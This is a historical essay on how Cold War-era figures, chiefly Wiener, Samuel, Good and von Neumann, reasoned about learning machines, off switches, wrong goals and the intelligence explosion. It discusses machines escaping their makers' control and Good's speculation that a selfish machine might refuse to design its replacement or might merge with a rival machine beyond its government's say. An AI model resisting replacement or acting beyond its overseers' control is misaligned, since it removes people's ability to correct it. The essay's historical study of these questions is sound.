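# How Early Cold War Defense Institutions Reasoned About Autonomous Machines and Their Control

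## The institutions, the machines and the three questions

Between 1945 and the mid-1960s the United States military came to depend on machines that worked faster than the people in charge of them. Digital computers combined radar reports and directed fighter aircraft, and nuclear weapons stood ready for orders that might have to go out within minutes. Some of the people who built these systems, and some who refused to, wrote down what they thought could go wrong. They did so decades before anyone spoke of AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of their vocabulary came from a single wartime project for aiming anti-aircraft guns.

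### The anti-aircraft predictor

By 1940 bombers flew so fast that a gunner who aimed straight at one was sure to miss. Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, write that a shell could be in flight for up to 20 seconds. A plane flying at 250 miles an hour covers well over a mile in that time, so the gunner had to aim at where it was going to be. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to build a machine that would predict that position.

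In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained why a plane's recent path gives some information about its next few seconds. The easy way to predict its position is to extend its course in a straight line, and pilots do fly straight when they can, because weaving keeps them in danger for longer. Once the first shell bursts, they swerve, but only within limits. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the plane. The controls change the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only then its position. A pilot under fire also tends to fall back on his training.

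To put this as mathematics, let f(t) be the plane's position at time t, measured along one direction, and let a be the number of seconds the shell will take. The predictor adds up past positions, giving the position s seconds ago the weight K(s), and the total is its estimate of f(t + a). The designer looks for the weights that make the average of

[f(t + a) − ∫ K(s) f(t − s) ds]²

as small as possible, where the integral runs over the whole past, from s = 0 to infinity. The best weights depend on the statistics of the flight. Wiener and Bigelow's early designs could follow a smooth curve very closely, but the better a design did on smooth curves, the more a small jolt set it oscillating. Once they knew how rough the path was likely to be, they could calculate the best compromise exactly.

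Wiener later called squared error the simplest criterion but not the only usable one. It does not quite match what a gunner wants, because a shell that misses by 1,000 yards is no worse than one that misses by 100, yet it adds a hundred times as much to the average squared error.

The predictor never worked well enough to use. The historian of science Peter Galison told Najafi in an interview that it could forecast a pilot's path only a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot were not much help with another. Wiener said more gently that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment, but that the government found other uses for the mathematics.

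The project involved a pilot in the plane and often a gun-pointer on the ground, and Wiener and Bigelow needed equations for both. They came to treat each person as a device with feedback, one that uses the measured result of an action to correct the next. Conway and Siegelman write in *Technology and Society* that Wiener had learned of feedback from Bigelow in 1941.

Wiener's example was the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman turns the wheel, and any difference between the wheel's position and the tiller's opens a steam valve that drives the tiller until the difference is gone. If something pushes back against the rudder, the difference grows and so does the flow of steam. Feedback can also be too strong. If each correction removes half of the remaining error, an error of 8 degrees becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, 8 degrees becomes 12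 on the other side, then 18 back on the first side, and the rudder swings wider until the mechanism breaks down. Engineers call this hunting. Delay can also cause it, because the correction is based on an error that has already changed.

Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot in this way when they reach for something like a pencil. He told them at once that the condition was well known, was called purpose tremor, and often went with injury to the cerebellum. In 1943 the three men published a paper that treated purposeful behavior in general as feedback toward a goal. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, regards this generalization from self-correcting machines to animals and people as the founding step of the new field. In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues named the field cybernetics, from the Greek word for steersman. It is the study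 of control and communication in animals and machines.

Some philosophers thought the 1943 definition of purpose was far too loose. Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that it would count a clock as purposeful if the clock happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and a colleague accepted that even a loaded roulette wheel was purposeful in their sense, but they called the wheel passive and a guided missile active. Military engineers could ignore this dispute because they wanted to know how well a person and a piece of equipment performed together. They called the pair a man-machine system.

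In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro counts at least three independent discoveries of these ideas, so a later engineer who wrote about feedback may not have got the idea from Wiener.

### Who paid, and for what

Nearly all the money came from the armed services. The Navy set up the Office of Naval Research in 1946 to manage research in its own laboratories and in universities and companies. By the end of 1948 the office was paying for about 40 percent of basic research in the United States (Flamm 1988, *Military Roots*), and it supported many of the early computers. Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, backed it as a stopgap until Congress could create a civilian science foundation, which it did in 1950.

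RAND began in 1946 as a contract between the Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, and the Douglas Aircraft Company. The contract was meant to retain the civilian scientists who had worked on the war. RAND's *Our History* dates its independence as a nonprofit corporation to 1948. A loan and a guarantee from the Ford Foundation gave it $1 million in working capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, but the Air Force remained its main customer. RAND sold analysis, for instance of how bombers could survive a surprise attack. The Air Force was free to ignore this analysis, so a RAND paper is good evidence of what its author thought but not of what the Air Force did.

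The Air Force, Army and Navy chartered Project Lincoln on July 26, 1951, to develop an air-defense system for the whole continent. MIT managed it, and it soon took the name MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The System Development Corporation grew out of RAND. In 1953 the Air Force gave RAND $1.2 million to develop a training program for air-defense crews, and in 1955 it asked RAND to help program SAGE, the computerized air-defense system that Lincoln was designing. According to Marzocco's internal history, *The Story of SDD* (1956), RAND's managers and trustees thought the job conflicted with RAND's main purpose, but took it because no other contractor was available and they thought it important to national defense. The work outgrew RAND, which moved it into a separate nonprofit. According to a December 1957 press release, the new corporation had a $20 million Air Force contract and nearly 1,800 employees.

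Sandia, in New Mexico, worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of making nuclear weapons. It started as a division of the Los Alamos laboratory and separated in 1949 under the management of Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T. Its engineers designed the parts of a weapon other than the nuclear explosive: fuzes, firing circuits and, later, locks.

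Strategic Air Command, formed in 1946, was an operational command, not a research body. It flew the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and later manned its land-based missiles. Its crews would have to work under whatever checks and locks the engineers devised, and its commanders had views about those controls.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the youngest of these bodies. The Defense Department created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to fund advanced research outside the military services' own programs. From 1962, one of its offices funded a large share of American computer science, including early work on artificial intelligence.

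### From hours of warning to minutes

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory says it was created in response to the bomb and to Soviet bombers that could cross the Arctic. George Valley, an MIT physics professor, began to worry about American air defenses when he heard of the test. The Air Force committee he later led reported in 1950 that the country was unprepared, according to History of Information's *Foundation of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SAGE*.

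A bomber flying 5,000 miles at 500 miles an hour is in the air for ten hours, and radar stations in the far north could detect it with several hours still to fly. Handling the radar reports used up some of that time. Each radar covered only one patch of sky, so operators had to telephone their reports to a center, where other people plotted them by hand, worked out which reports belonged to the same plane, compared the result with the flight plans of friendly aircraft and sent up a fighter. The bomber moved eight miles every minute while they worked. By 1957 there were some 30,000 flights a day over the country to sort through. A fast computer could speed up this work much more than additional people with telephones could.

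Judging by MIT's Whirlwind computer, military funding followed the threat. The Navy commissioned Whirlwind in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. The simulator had to respond as quickly as a pilot moved the controls, so the engineers chose a digital machine. Costs rose, and for fiscal 1949 MIT requested almost $1.5 million, which Flamm calculates was roughly 80 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. The Navy cut Whirlwind's budget, and in 1950 a review panel concluded that the computer had no suitable mission. By then the Air Force was concerned about the Soviet bomb and the Korean War. It paid about two thirds of Whirlwind's costs in fiscal 1951 because a computer fast enough to keep up with a pilot might also keep up with an air battle.

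Missiles also made the problem worse by shortening the time for a decision. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957. Such a missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, and radar could not detect it until it had risen above the horizon, which left perhaps fifteen minutes of warning. In that time somebody had to judge whether the radar was right, reach the president, get a decision, and send orders to crews who had to take off or launch before the warheads landed. Every minute spent checking the alarm left less time for the response. Bombers that took off on a false alarm could turn around, but a ballistic missile could not be called back after launch.

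### Three questions and the evidence on each

The question of automation risk is what could go wrong when a machine acts faster than people can follow, or does what its makers told it to do but not what they wanted. Most of the evidence consists of theoretical arguments, many of them Wiener's, and forecasts by mathematicians and analysts of what machines would soon be able to do. The forecasts came with at least rough dates, so later readers can check them. The arguments are harder to evaluate because in 1950 there were hardly any machines to test them on, so readers have to judge them by their reasoning.

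The next question, human control of command systems, is about who should have the final say over weapons and whether that person can really exercise it in the time available. There is much more evidence on this question, but its quality varies widely. Strategists argued about whether retaliation should ever be automatic. Analysts calculated the odds of an accidental nuclear explosion, but because none had occurred, they had to assume many of their numbers. Psychologists ran experiments in which volunteers and airmen watched radar screens, but these people knew that no attack was coming. The systems in service left a record of real faults and false alarms, though the organizations that had the faults usually investigated them themselves.

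The remaining question is about refusal, a researcher's decision to withhold knowledge or labor from a project on moral grounds. Wiener broke with military work after the war, and others later did the same. Their letters and resignations show what they decided and the reasons they gave, but are much weaker evidence of whether refusing changed anything, since somebody else may have done the work.

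### Limits of the record

Much of this history was secret, and some of it still is. British codebreakers had an electronic machine, Colossus, running in 1943. The details stayed secret until the mid-1970s, as Flamm notes, so open histories of the computer left it out for thirty years. An MIT student's thesis on feedback devices, written before the United States entered the war, stayed classified until 1972. Wiener's report on prediction, nicknamed the Yellow Peril for its yellow covers, was first secret, then restricted, and was not published until 1949. Marzocco's history of the RAND division was unclassified, but a notice on its cover prohibited quoting or citing it in RAND's outside publications.

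Outside critics could publish, while analysts with clearances often could not, so someone who read only what was in print in 1960 might have thought that the insiders were not worried. Declassification has corrected some of that impression, but unevenly, because reviewers black out passages and often release a document only if someone has asked for it. Soviet military files are even harder to obtain. The institutions' own histories are useful for dates and contracts but less so for quarrels and failures.

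Secrecy also matters for tracing how ideas spread. If a paper was classified until 1990 and a researcher without a clearance published the same idea in 1985, that researcher very probably worked it out independently, unless a colleague disclosed it. When the paper was public all along, the similarity alone doesn't show whether the researcher borrowed the idea, and it takes a citation, a letter or a shared teacher to show a link.

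## Wiener and Samuel on whether a learning machine can escape its makers' control

Norbert Wiener presented his main argument about automation risk in a lecture at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on December 27, 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a version in May 1960. That September it printed a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written Wiener's best piece of evidence, a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel and Wiener agreed on what the program had done but disagreed almost completely about what its performance meant.

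### The program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and he offered game-playing machines as the counterexample. People inferred from this belief that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing. Wiener thought the belief had led them to laugh off a real danger.

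A simple checkers program gives every legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. As Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the score can be a weighted sum of things that good players care about, such as how many squares a player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces are left:

score = a × command + b × mobility + c × pieces

Suppose move A rates 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces, while move B rates 1, 3 and 2 (the ratings are invented). With weights of 10, 3 and 2, A scores 25 and B scores 23, so the program plays A. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, A scores 26 and B scores 29, so it plays B.

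A program with fixed weights can be beaten by the same trick every time. A learning program records its games and, between them, searches for weights that give high scores to positions found mostly in games it won, then uses those weights in later games. The programmer chose what to score and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but the weights themselves depend on the games it played, including the opponents' moves.

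Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such a program could beat the person who wrote it. It was still clumsy at finishing a game, because it used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. He admitted in 1964 that Samuel was not a checkers expert, and that with a little more instruction and practice Samuel could beat the program again.

This fairly modest evidence shows that a programmer can write every rule and still not know what the program will play. Samuel could stop the game whenever he liked, so it doesn't show that he had lost control of anything he cared about. Wiener's claim is weaker than it sounds, since he wrote only that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

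Wiener did expect the gap to widen. The simplest machines followed a fixed policy, and newer ones improved their policy as they went. He saw no particular limit to how many more levels engineers could add, although he thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time. The statistician I. J. Good soon extended a related idea to machines that design better machines. Chess was harder than checkers because the opening, middle and end of the game need different strategies. Wiener's friends expected a program to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. It took roughly 23, according to a note on Fermat's Library's copy of Wiener's article.

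### Why an off switch may not help

Wiener conceded that people can probably come to understand any machine they build. But he worried that a machine much faster than people might finish its task before anyone understood how it was doing it, when it would be too late to object.

Wiener argued that an off switch, the obvious safeguard, does not give control to an operator who lacks timely information. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons send back no information about the body's position. He also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

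This is the time-scale problem. Wiener stated it in words, but it can go into an inequality. Start the clock when the machine begins to go wrong. People keep control only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm.

Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no other figures, but suppose the factory makes 1,000,000 bottles a month and customers buy 600,000. If each bottle costs 5 cents to make, the owner loses $20,000 a month on the 400,000 unsold bottles, and with $120,000 in reserve he will be bankrupt in six months.

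His sales figures come out every three months and take another month to compile, so he may notice nothing for 4 months. He then needs 2.5 months to work out that this is not a seasonal dip and half a month to shut down the furnaces, for a total of 7 months when he has only 6. A switch that stopped the factory instantly would only reduce the total to 6.5 months. Prompt monthly figures would help far more, because he would notice within 1 month and finish in 4, soon enough to survive.

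If the factory runs twice as fast, it makes 2,000,000 bottles a month, 1,400,000 go unsold, and the owner loses $70,000 a month. His reserve lasts about seven weeks, so the same four-month response is much too slow.

A cautious factory owner could argue that he doesn't need to understand the machine, because he could stop the factory on suspicion or fit a device that halts production when the warehouse is full. This works well for bottles, since a false alarm loses a few days' output. It is less suitable for a commander with fifteen minutes of missile warning, who may lose the chance to respond if he stops to check.

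Wiener discussed automatic safeguards in *God and Golem, Inc.* Engineers were then very fond of "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. A pump, for example, can fail by emptying itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought such devices were legitimate and useful against a danger somebody had already recognized, but of very little value against any other.

The 1960 article closes with the same problem in reverse, with the person as the faster partner. Wiener wrote that scientific research moves so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in one person's life. A scientist therefore sees only a small part of what follows from a discovery. He wanted scientists to make the effort to imagine the uses of their work in advance, and not to assume that employing new powers faster is always better.

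### Winning the war game and losing the country

The factory owner also asked for the wrong thing. He wanted profit but told the machine to maximize production. Wiener thought that generals could make the same mistake in a war.

A learning machine needs a record to learn from, and in Wiener's view so does a good commander. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematical theory of games assumes that an opponent will make the best possible move. Admiral Nelson instead judged from past battles that the continental navies were inexperienced, and took risks that would have been foolish against a perfect enemy. The checkers program improved in a similar way, by studying old games.

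Nuclear war offers no record from which a machine could learn. Wiener wrote that enough experience to train one "would probably see humanity already wiped out". The weapons were also changing so fast that old experience would soon mislead. The builders would therefore have to use war games, as staff officers did, and somebody would have to write the rules for deciding who had won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

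In this story the machine works properly and achieves the goal it was given, but the goal is wrong. Wiener wrote that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...". This statement of the wrong-purpose problem became famous among AI safety researchers after the computer scientist Stuart Russell took it up.

Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals applied to machines that people cannot usefully interrupt, because the action is too fast and cannot be undone. A badly chosen goal in a slow machine is a nuisance that people can correct as they go, but it leads to disaster when the people watching cannot step in soon enough.

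Wiener had long since given up military work, and he was guessing as an outsider, with little evidence that anyone planned to build such a machine. The mathematician Claude Shannon had suggested that a chess program might be a first step toward one that evaluated military situations, and Wiener took this seriously. In 1960 he called it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would help decide when to push the button, and he thought simpler automatic devices were probably already in use. In a 1964 interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said he would be very surprised if nobody was considering it, because the ideas were already in circulation.

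Wiener's comparison with slavery is the weakest part of his article. He argued that a slave owner wants a slave who is both obedient and intelligent enough to be useful, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master. As machines improved, Wiener thought, the world came closer to the catastrophe imagined by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines dominate people.

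But the Greek slave in Wiener's analogy had his own wishes before he was enslaved, and Wiener doesn't explain how a machine would acquire any. A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. A helper that works out all the details also decides them, and an owner who cannot follow the reasoning has little choice but to approve the result.

### Wiener's milder view in the early 1950s

A decade earlier, Wiener had mostly worried about what people would do with machines. In 1947 he saw "a very slight hope" that the benefits of cybernetics would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. In 1949 he wrote *The Machine Age* for The New York Times, which never published it, and the essay stayed in an MIT archive until 2012. He warned in the essay that automation would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories kept valuing people as they did, a line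 that BeyondTHC reprints from a later Times article.

Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 and revised it in 1954. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, describes the first edition as a protest against the selfish exploitation of machines, and the revision as more philosophical and less political. In the revised text, Wiener discusses the Dominican friar Père Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect statistics on human behavior and make the state the best-informed player in every human contest.

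Wiener feared the people who might use such a machine to control everyone else, and political leaders who might govern just as mechanically without one. He was not afraid that the machine itself would seize power, because he thought it far too crude to show even a thousandth of a person's independent purpose. He wrote that Butler's conquering machines were a figure of speech and should not be taken too seriously.

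Even so, in the 1954 book Wiener already distinguished preferences, which a machine can learn to change, from constraints, which its builders fix permanently. He warned that if the rules of chess are not among the constraints, a chess machine that learns may turn "without notice" into a machine that does a quite different job.

Wiener also used two stories to distinguish two kinds of dangerous machine. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a magic paw for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and lets out an angry djinnee. Wiener compared the paw to machines that cannot learn, which carry out their instructions literally. He compared the djinnee to machines that can learn, because nothing obliges them to make the decisions people would have made.

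Wiener's paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, from about 1952, was milder still. According to Samuel (1981), Wiener held that the machine was at a much lower level of organization than a person, and that its dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. Wiener thought the machine age might be one of great prosperity if people kept control of their means of production.

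By 1960 Wiener was telling readers of *Science* that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". Samuel's checkers program probably had a lot to do with it. In his 1954 book, Wiener had written that the time was not yet ripe for a chess machine that learns. Five years later the program had learned checkers well enough to beat Samuel, and Wiener could argue from a real machine as well as from fairy tales.

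### Samuel's reply

Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the passage reprinted by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. He argued that a machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed, and that nothing comes out that has not been put in, except when it malfunctions. Wiener had set out to discredit this last belief. Samuel granted that a machine may seem to have intentions, but said these are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified.

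Samuel's argument carries weight because he alone knew in detail how the checkers program worked. He gave the program the goal of winning and wrote the rule by which it adjusted its weights to pursue that goal. If it played the same games again from the same start, it would arrive at the same weights, barring any deliberate use of chance. Every wish in the process was Samuel's. The program's play surprised him, but that isn't evidence that it had a will of its own. Long division can surprise people too, because they don't know the tenth digit of a quotient before working it out.

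The argument seriously weakens the comparison with slavery. The Greek philosopher could scheme against his master because he had plans of his own, and a program has none. On Samuel's view, talk of machines escaping control also understates people's responsibility, because a person specified whatever the machine did. Samuel (1962) kept to this position in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and that some difficult problems ought in all justice to go to machines.

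Samuel ended the 1960 passage by arguing that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The second belief would not have troubled Wiener much. Since 1943 he had treated purpose, in both people and machines, as feedback toward a goal, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that the checkers program learned in a way no different in principle from a human player. Samuel also left out a third option, that people are mechanical and still have wills.

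### A machine that does as it is told

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener took up the objection that everything had been "built in" to the machine. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but replied that the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them all, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty beating the machine.

Samuel addressed where a machine's behavior comes from, while Wiener asked whether the designer can know that behavior in time and whether he would want it if he did. Even if Samuel is right, a factory owner can go bankrupt by having a machine maximize bottle production. He chose that goal and specified it in advance, but left out the condition that somebody buy the bottles.

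The same applies to the war machine. Its programmer specifies victory, defined by the rules of a game. The machine then uses further rules, also written by the programmer, to derive the subsidiary intention of letting its own side's cities burn. Samuel's phrase describes quite accurately how this could happen. He had a good answer to the fear of a rebellious machine, but not to the problem of a machine given the wrong purpose. If anything, his argument made that problem worse, since nothing would lead a machine with no will of its own to refuse a terrible order.

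By 1964 Wiener himself had moved toward seeing the learning machine as obedient. Ten years earlier he had compared it to the djinnee, but now he expected automation, especially automation that learns, to be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw. He warned that if the programmer does not write survival into the definition of victory, the machine will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether machines smarter than people were coming, he answered that if people let that happen, it would be suicide, not assassination. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said machines would not declare war unless people set them up to do so.

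Popular writers tended to mix the two fears together. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for Fortune, Burck (1964) listed the sorcerer's apprentice alongside Frankenstein's monster as examples of one ancient fear. But the monster turns on its maker, while the danger of the apprentice's broom is that it keeps fetching water as instructed. Samuel's reply does not address this second danger.

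Checkers is a poor test of the wrong-purpose problem because its rules define exactly what winning is. Someone defending Samuel could argue that a wrong purpose is an ordinary programming mistake, which programmers fix by testing. That works in checkers, where the winner is obvious, a loss does no harm, and the programmer can change something and play again. Nobody had a comparable rule for winning a nuclear war, and nobody could fight the war again after correcting a mistake.

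Wiener explained the difference by pointing to feedback, which usually lets people change course before it is too late. If nobody can inspect the process until it is finished, the designer has to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless there was a handle he could grab before it hit a tree. The handle works if the rider sees the tree early enough. Wiener and Samuel's real disagreement was over how often people would be able to intervene in time, which neither of them had measured.

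Wiener wanted to keep a person involved where people could not state a goal exactly. His main example was machine translation. One test was to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, then see whether the result was recognizably the original. He considered this test necessary but not sufficient, and did not expect linguists to produce a complete set of rules for good translation. He proposed instead that the machine offer several versions of each sentence and that an expert translator choose among them, correcting the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil. He wanted medical machines to work the same way, picking out evidence for a doctor, who would make the diagnosis.

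The remedy depends on having an expert who can tell good output from bad. Wiener pointed out that there are no experts in atomic warfare, so his proposal fails in the case that worried him most. In the interview he suggested building systems to show what would happen if somebody pushed the button under many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. Such a system would be based on just as little experience, but a person would at least receive its output before any mistake could affect the missiles.

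Wiener also doubted that people would always want to make the decision themselves. He thought some admirers of gadgets liked machines because a machine could take the blame. Firing squads are issued some blank cartridges for a similar reason, and he expected the official who pushed the button in the next war to ease his conscience in the same way. Samuel also objected to blaming the computer for human failings, and the two men were much closer on this point than either acknowledged.

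### Samuel's comments of 1981

Wiener died in March 1964. In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani was preparing an edition of Wiener's collected works, and Samuel, by then at Stanford, wrote comments on the early paper about automatic machinery. Several drafts survive from March 3 and 4. In a covering letter, Samuel (1981) told Masani that he had found it "very difficult to differ with Professor Wiener as much as I do" and still write a satisfactory review.

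He liked the early paper and called it level-headed, but thought it a poor forecast. Wiener had expected the automatic factory to arrive sooner than it did, and had doubted that computers would take over the work of clerks and librarians. Office computing had gone far beyond Wiener's expectations. Factories had been harder to automate, partly because few people in the early 1950s understood how much even menial factory work depends on vision.

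Samuel was much harsher about the later work. In drafts from both days, he accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", citing the 1960 article as an example, and regretted that Wiener did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In another passage in the March 4 file, however, he supposed that the obsession would have grown if Wiener had foreseen modern chips. In a further fragment, he wrote that people who follow Wiener do science and civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

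A revision Samuel made on March 4 matters more than the insults. His draft from the day before only quoted Wiener's old sentence about machines embodying human stupidities and shortcomings. He now added that computers had become more complex, "but the conclusion is still valid". A fast machine that embodies its makers' shortcomings is very close to what Wiener was warning about in 1964. Samuel seems to have kept arguing against what Wiener wrote in 1960, when he brought in the scheming slave, and to have taken little notice of his later writing about the monkey's paw.

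Samuel judged the fears largely unjustified because no disaster had occurred. That is some evidence against a general alarm about computers, but weaker evidence against Wiener's specific argument, which applies when somebody gives a fast machine a decision that nobody can reverse. Samuel named no case in which anyone had tried this. Samuel (1984) came close to admitting the difficulty when he commented on three more of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. Some of Wiener's concerns had proved unnecessary, he wrote, "or perhaps it was his timely warnings that saved us" from some of the trouble. Those papers dealt with jobs, factories and speculative bubbles, but the same doubt applies to the machine for pushing the button. If nobody built one, the warning may have been needless or it may have worked.

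## What defense mathematicians and analysts expected of thinking machines

Samuel and Wiener argued about a checkers program that people could watch play. Other mathematicians and analysts in and around the defense agencies wrote about thinking machines that nobody had built. They wrote much more about when these machines would arrive than about how anyone would control them, and some predicted a specific year.

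### Good's guess of 1978

The British statistician I. J. Good spent most of his early career on secret work. During the Second World War, he was chief statistician on Alan Turing's codebreaking team, according to a passage on Bookmate. He then worked for about a decade at Government Communications Headquarters, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and later for the Admiralty. In the early 1960s he moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American nonprofit that did research for the Pentagon.

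In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short 1962 essay, Good made fun of the saying that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to, except when it goes wrong. He thought this cliché was wearing thin, since programs could by then play checkers and prove theorems. As an example, he described a program that found a better proof than its programmers would have thought of. It had to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, OA and OB, also has equal angles at A and B. The program compared the triangle AOB with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. The two match in every side and in the angle at O, so the angle at A must equal the angle at B.

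In a note, Good suggested that people tend to say a machine has made a judgment when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected this to happen with machines that learn by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever process led to a success. Wiener saw the same gap in understanding as a danger, but Good went on to ask when a machine should reinforce itself. If a machine sorts objects into classes, and the objects in each class turn out to be alike in ways it didn't use for the sorting, the classes are probably real. The machine should then strengthen the process that found them, without needing a person to confirm that it was right.

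Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. He expected science to advance far faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

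He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

Good mentioned control briefly. He expected the machines to give useful political advice if they were "properly 'motivated'". The only objection to this condition that he addressed was that a machine cannot have motives, and he replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. He also saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, since that would be in its own interest.

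Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he suggested, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

Good was at least half joking, but in his story neither government has a say. An American machine that can choose to merge with a Russian one is already beyond American control, and Good didn't explain why it would obey the United Nations. He wanted to stop the machines from fighting each other but seems not to have considered that they might agree on something people did not want.

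### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea a tighter form. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints his note on how he wrote it: he gave talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft that April and amended it in May 1964. He also thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The argument runs as follows:

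1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

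The third step follows from the definition. The fourth needs a further assumption, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to only a small gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first machine has a design ability of 100. If each machine designs a successor that is 50 percent better, ability rises to 150, 225 and 337.5, and passes 5,000 by the tenth redesign. But if the first redesign adds 50 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, ability never reaches 200. Good's argument does not show which of these is more realistic.

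In 1962 he had considered one possible obstacle, that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organize, as companies and countries can. This would explain why people are not much cleverer. He preferred other explanations, including that a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy, a problem machines don't have.

Good concluded that the machine would be the last necessary invention, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Besides being obedient, the machine would have to know how people could control it and tell them truthfully, and they would have to be able to use the answer. Since it is by definition much cleverer than they are, they may not be able to tell good advice from bad. If they already had a way to make sure it was honest, they would have solved much of the problem they wanted to ask it about.

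A defender of Good could answer that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with many mathematical proofs. That would help if the machine could put its advice in a form people can check. Samuel would presumably have expected the machine to be docile anyway, but a docile machine can still be given the wrong purpose, which was Wiener's concern.

Good wrote, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The same collection includes his sentence about the last invention but leaves out the condition. By 1965 he had become more cautious about the date. SuperintelligenceRecord's *good-1965*, a list of forecasts, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

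### Von Neumann's doubts about safe technology

John von Neumann wrote about dangerous technology from inside the government. When Fortune published his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" in June 1955, he was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and had chaired the committee that urged the Air Force to speed up work on intercontinental missiles.

Von Neumann thought technology was outgrowing the planet. He observed that people had mostly used faster machines to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits set the pace of most affairs. For a long while they could spread over more territory, but nuclear weapons could now affect the whole earth. Wiener's time-scale problem starts from the same mismatch between fast machines and slow people, but von Neumann worried about how much of the world each mistake would affect.

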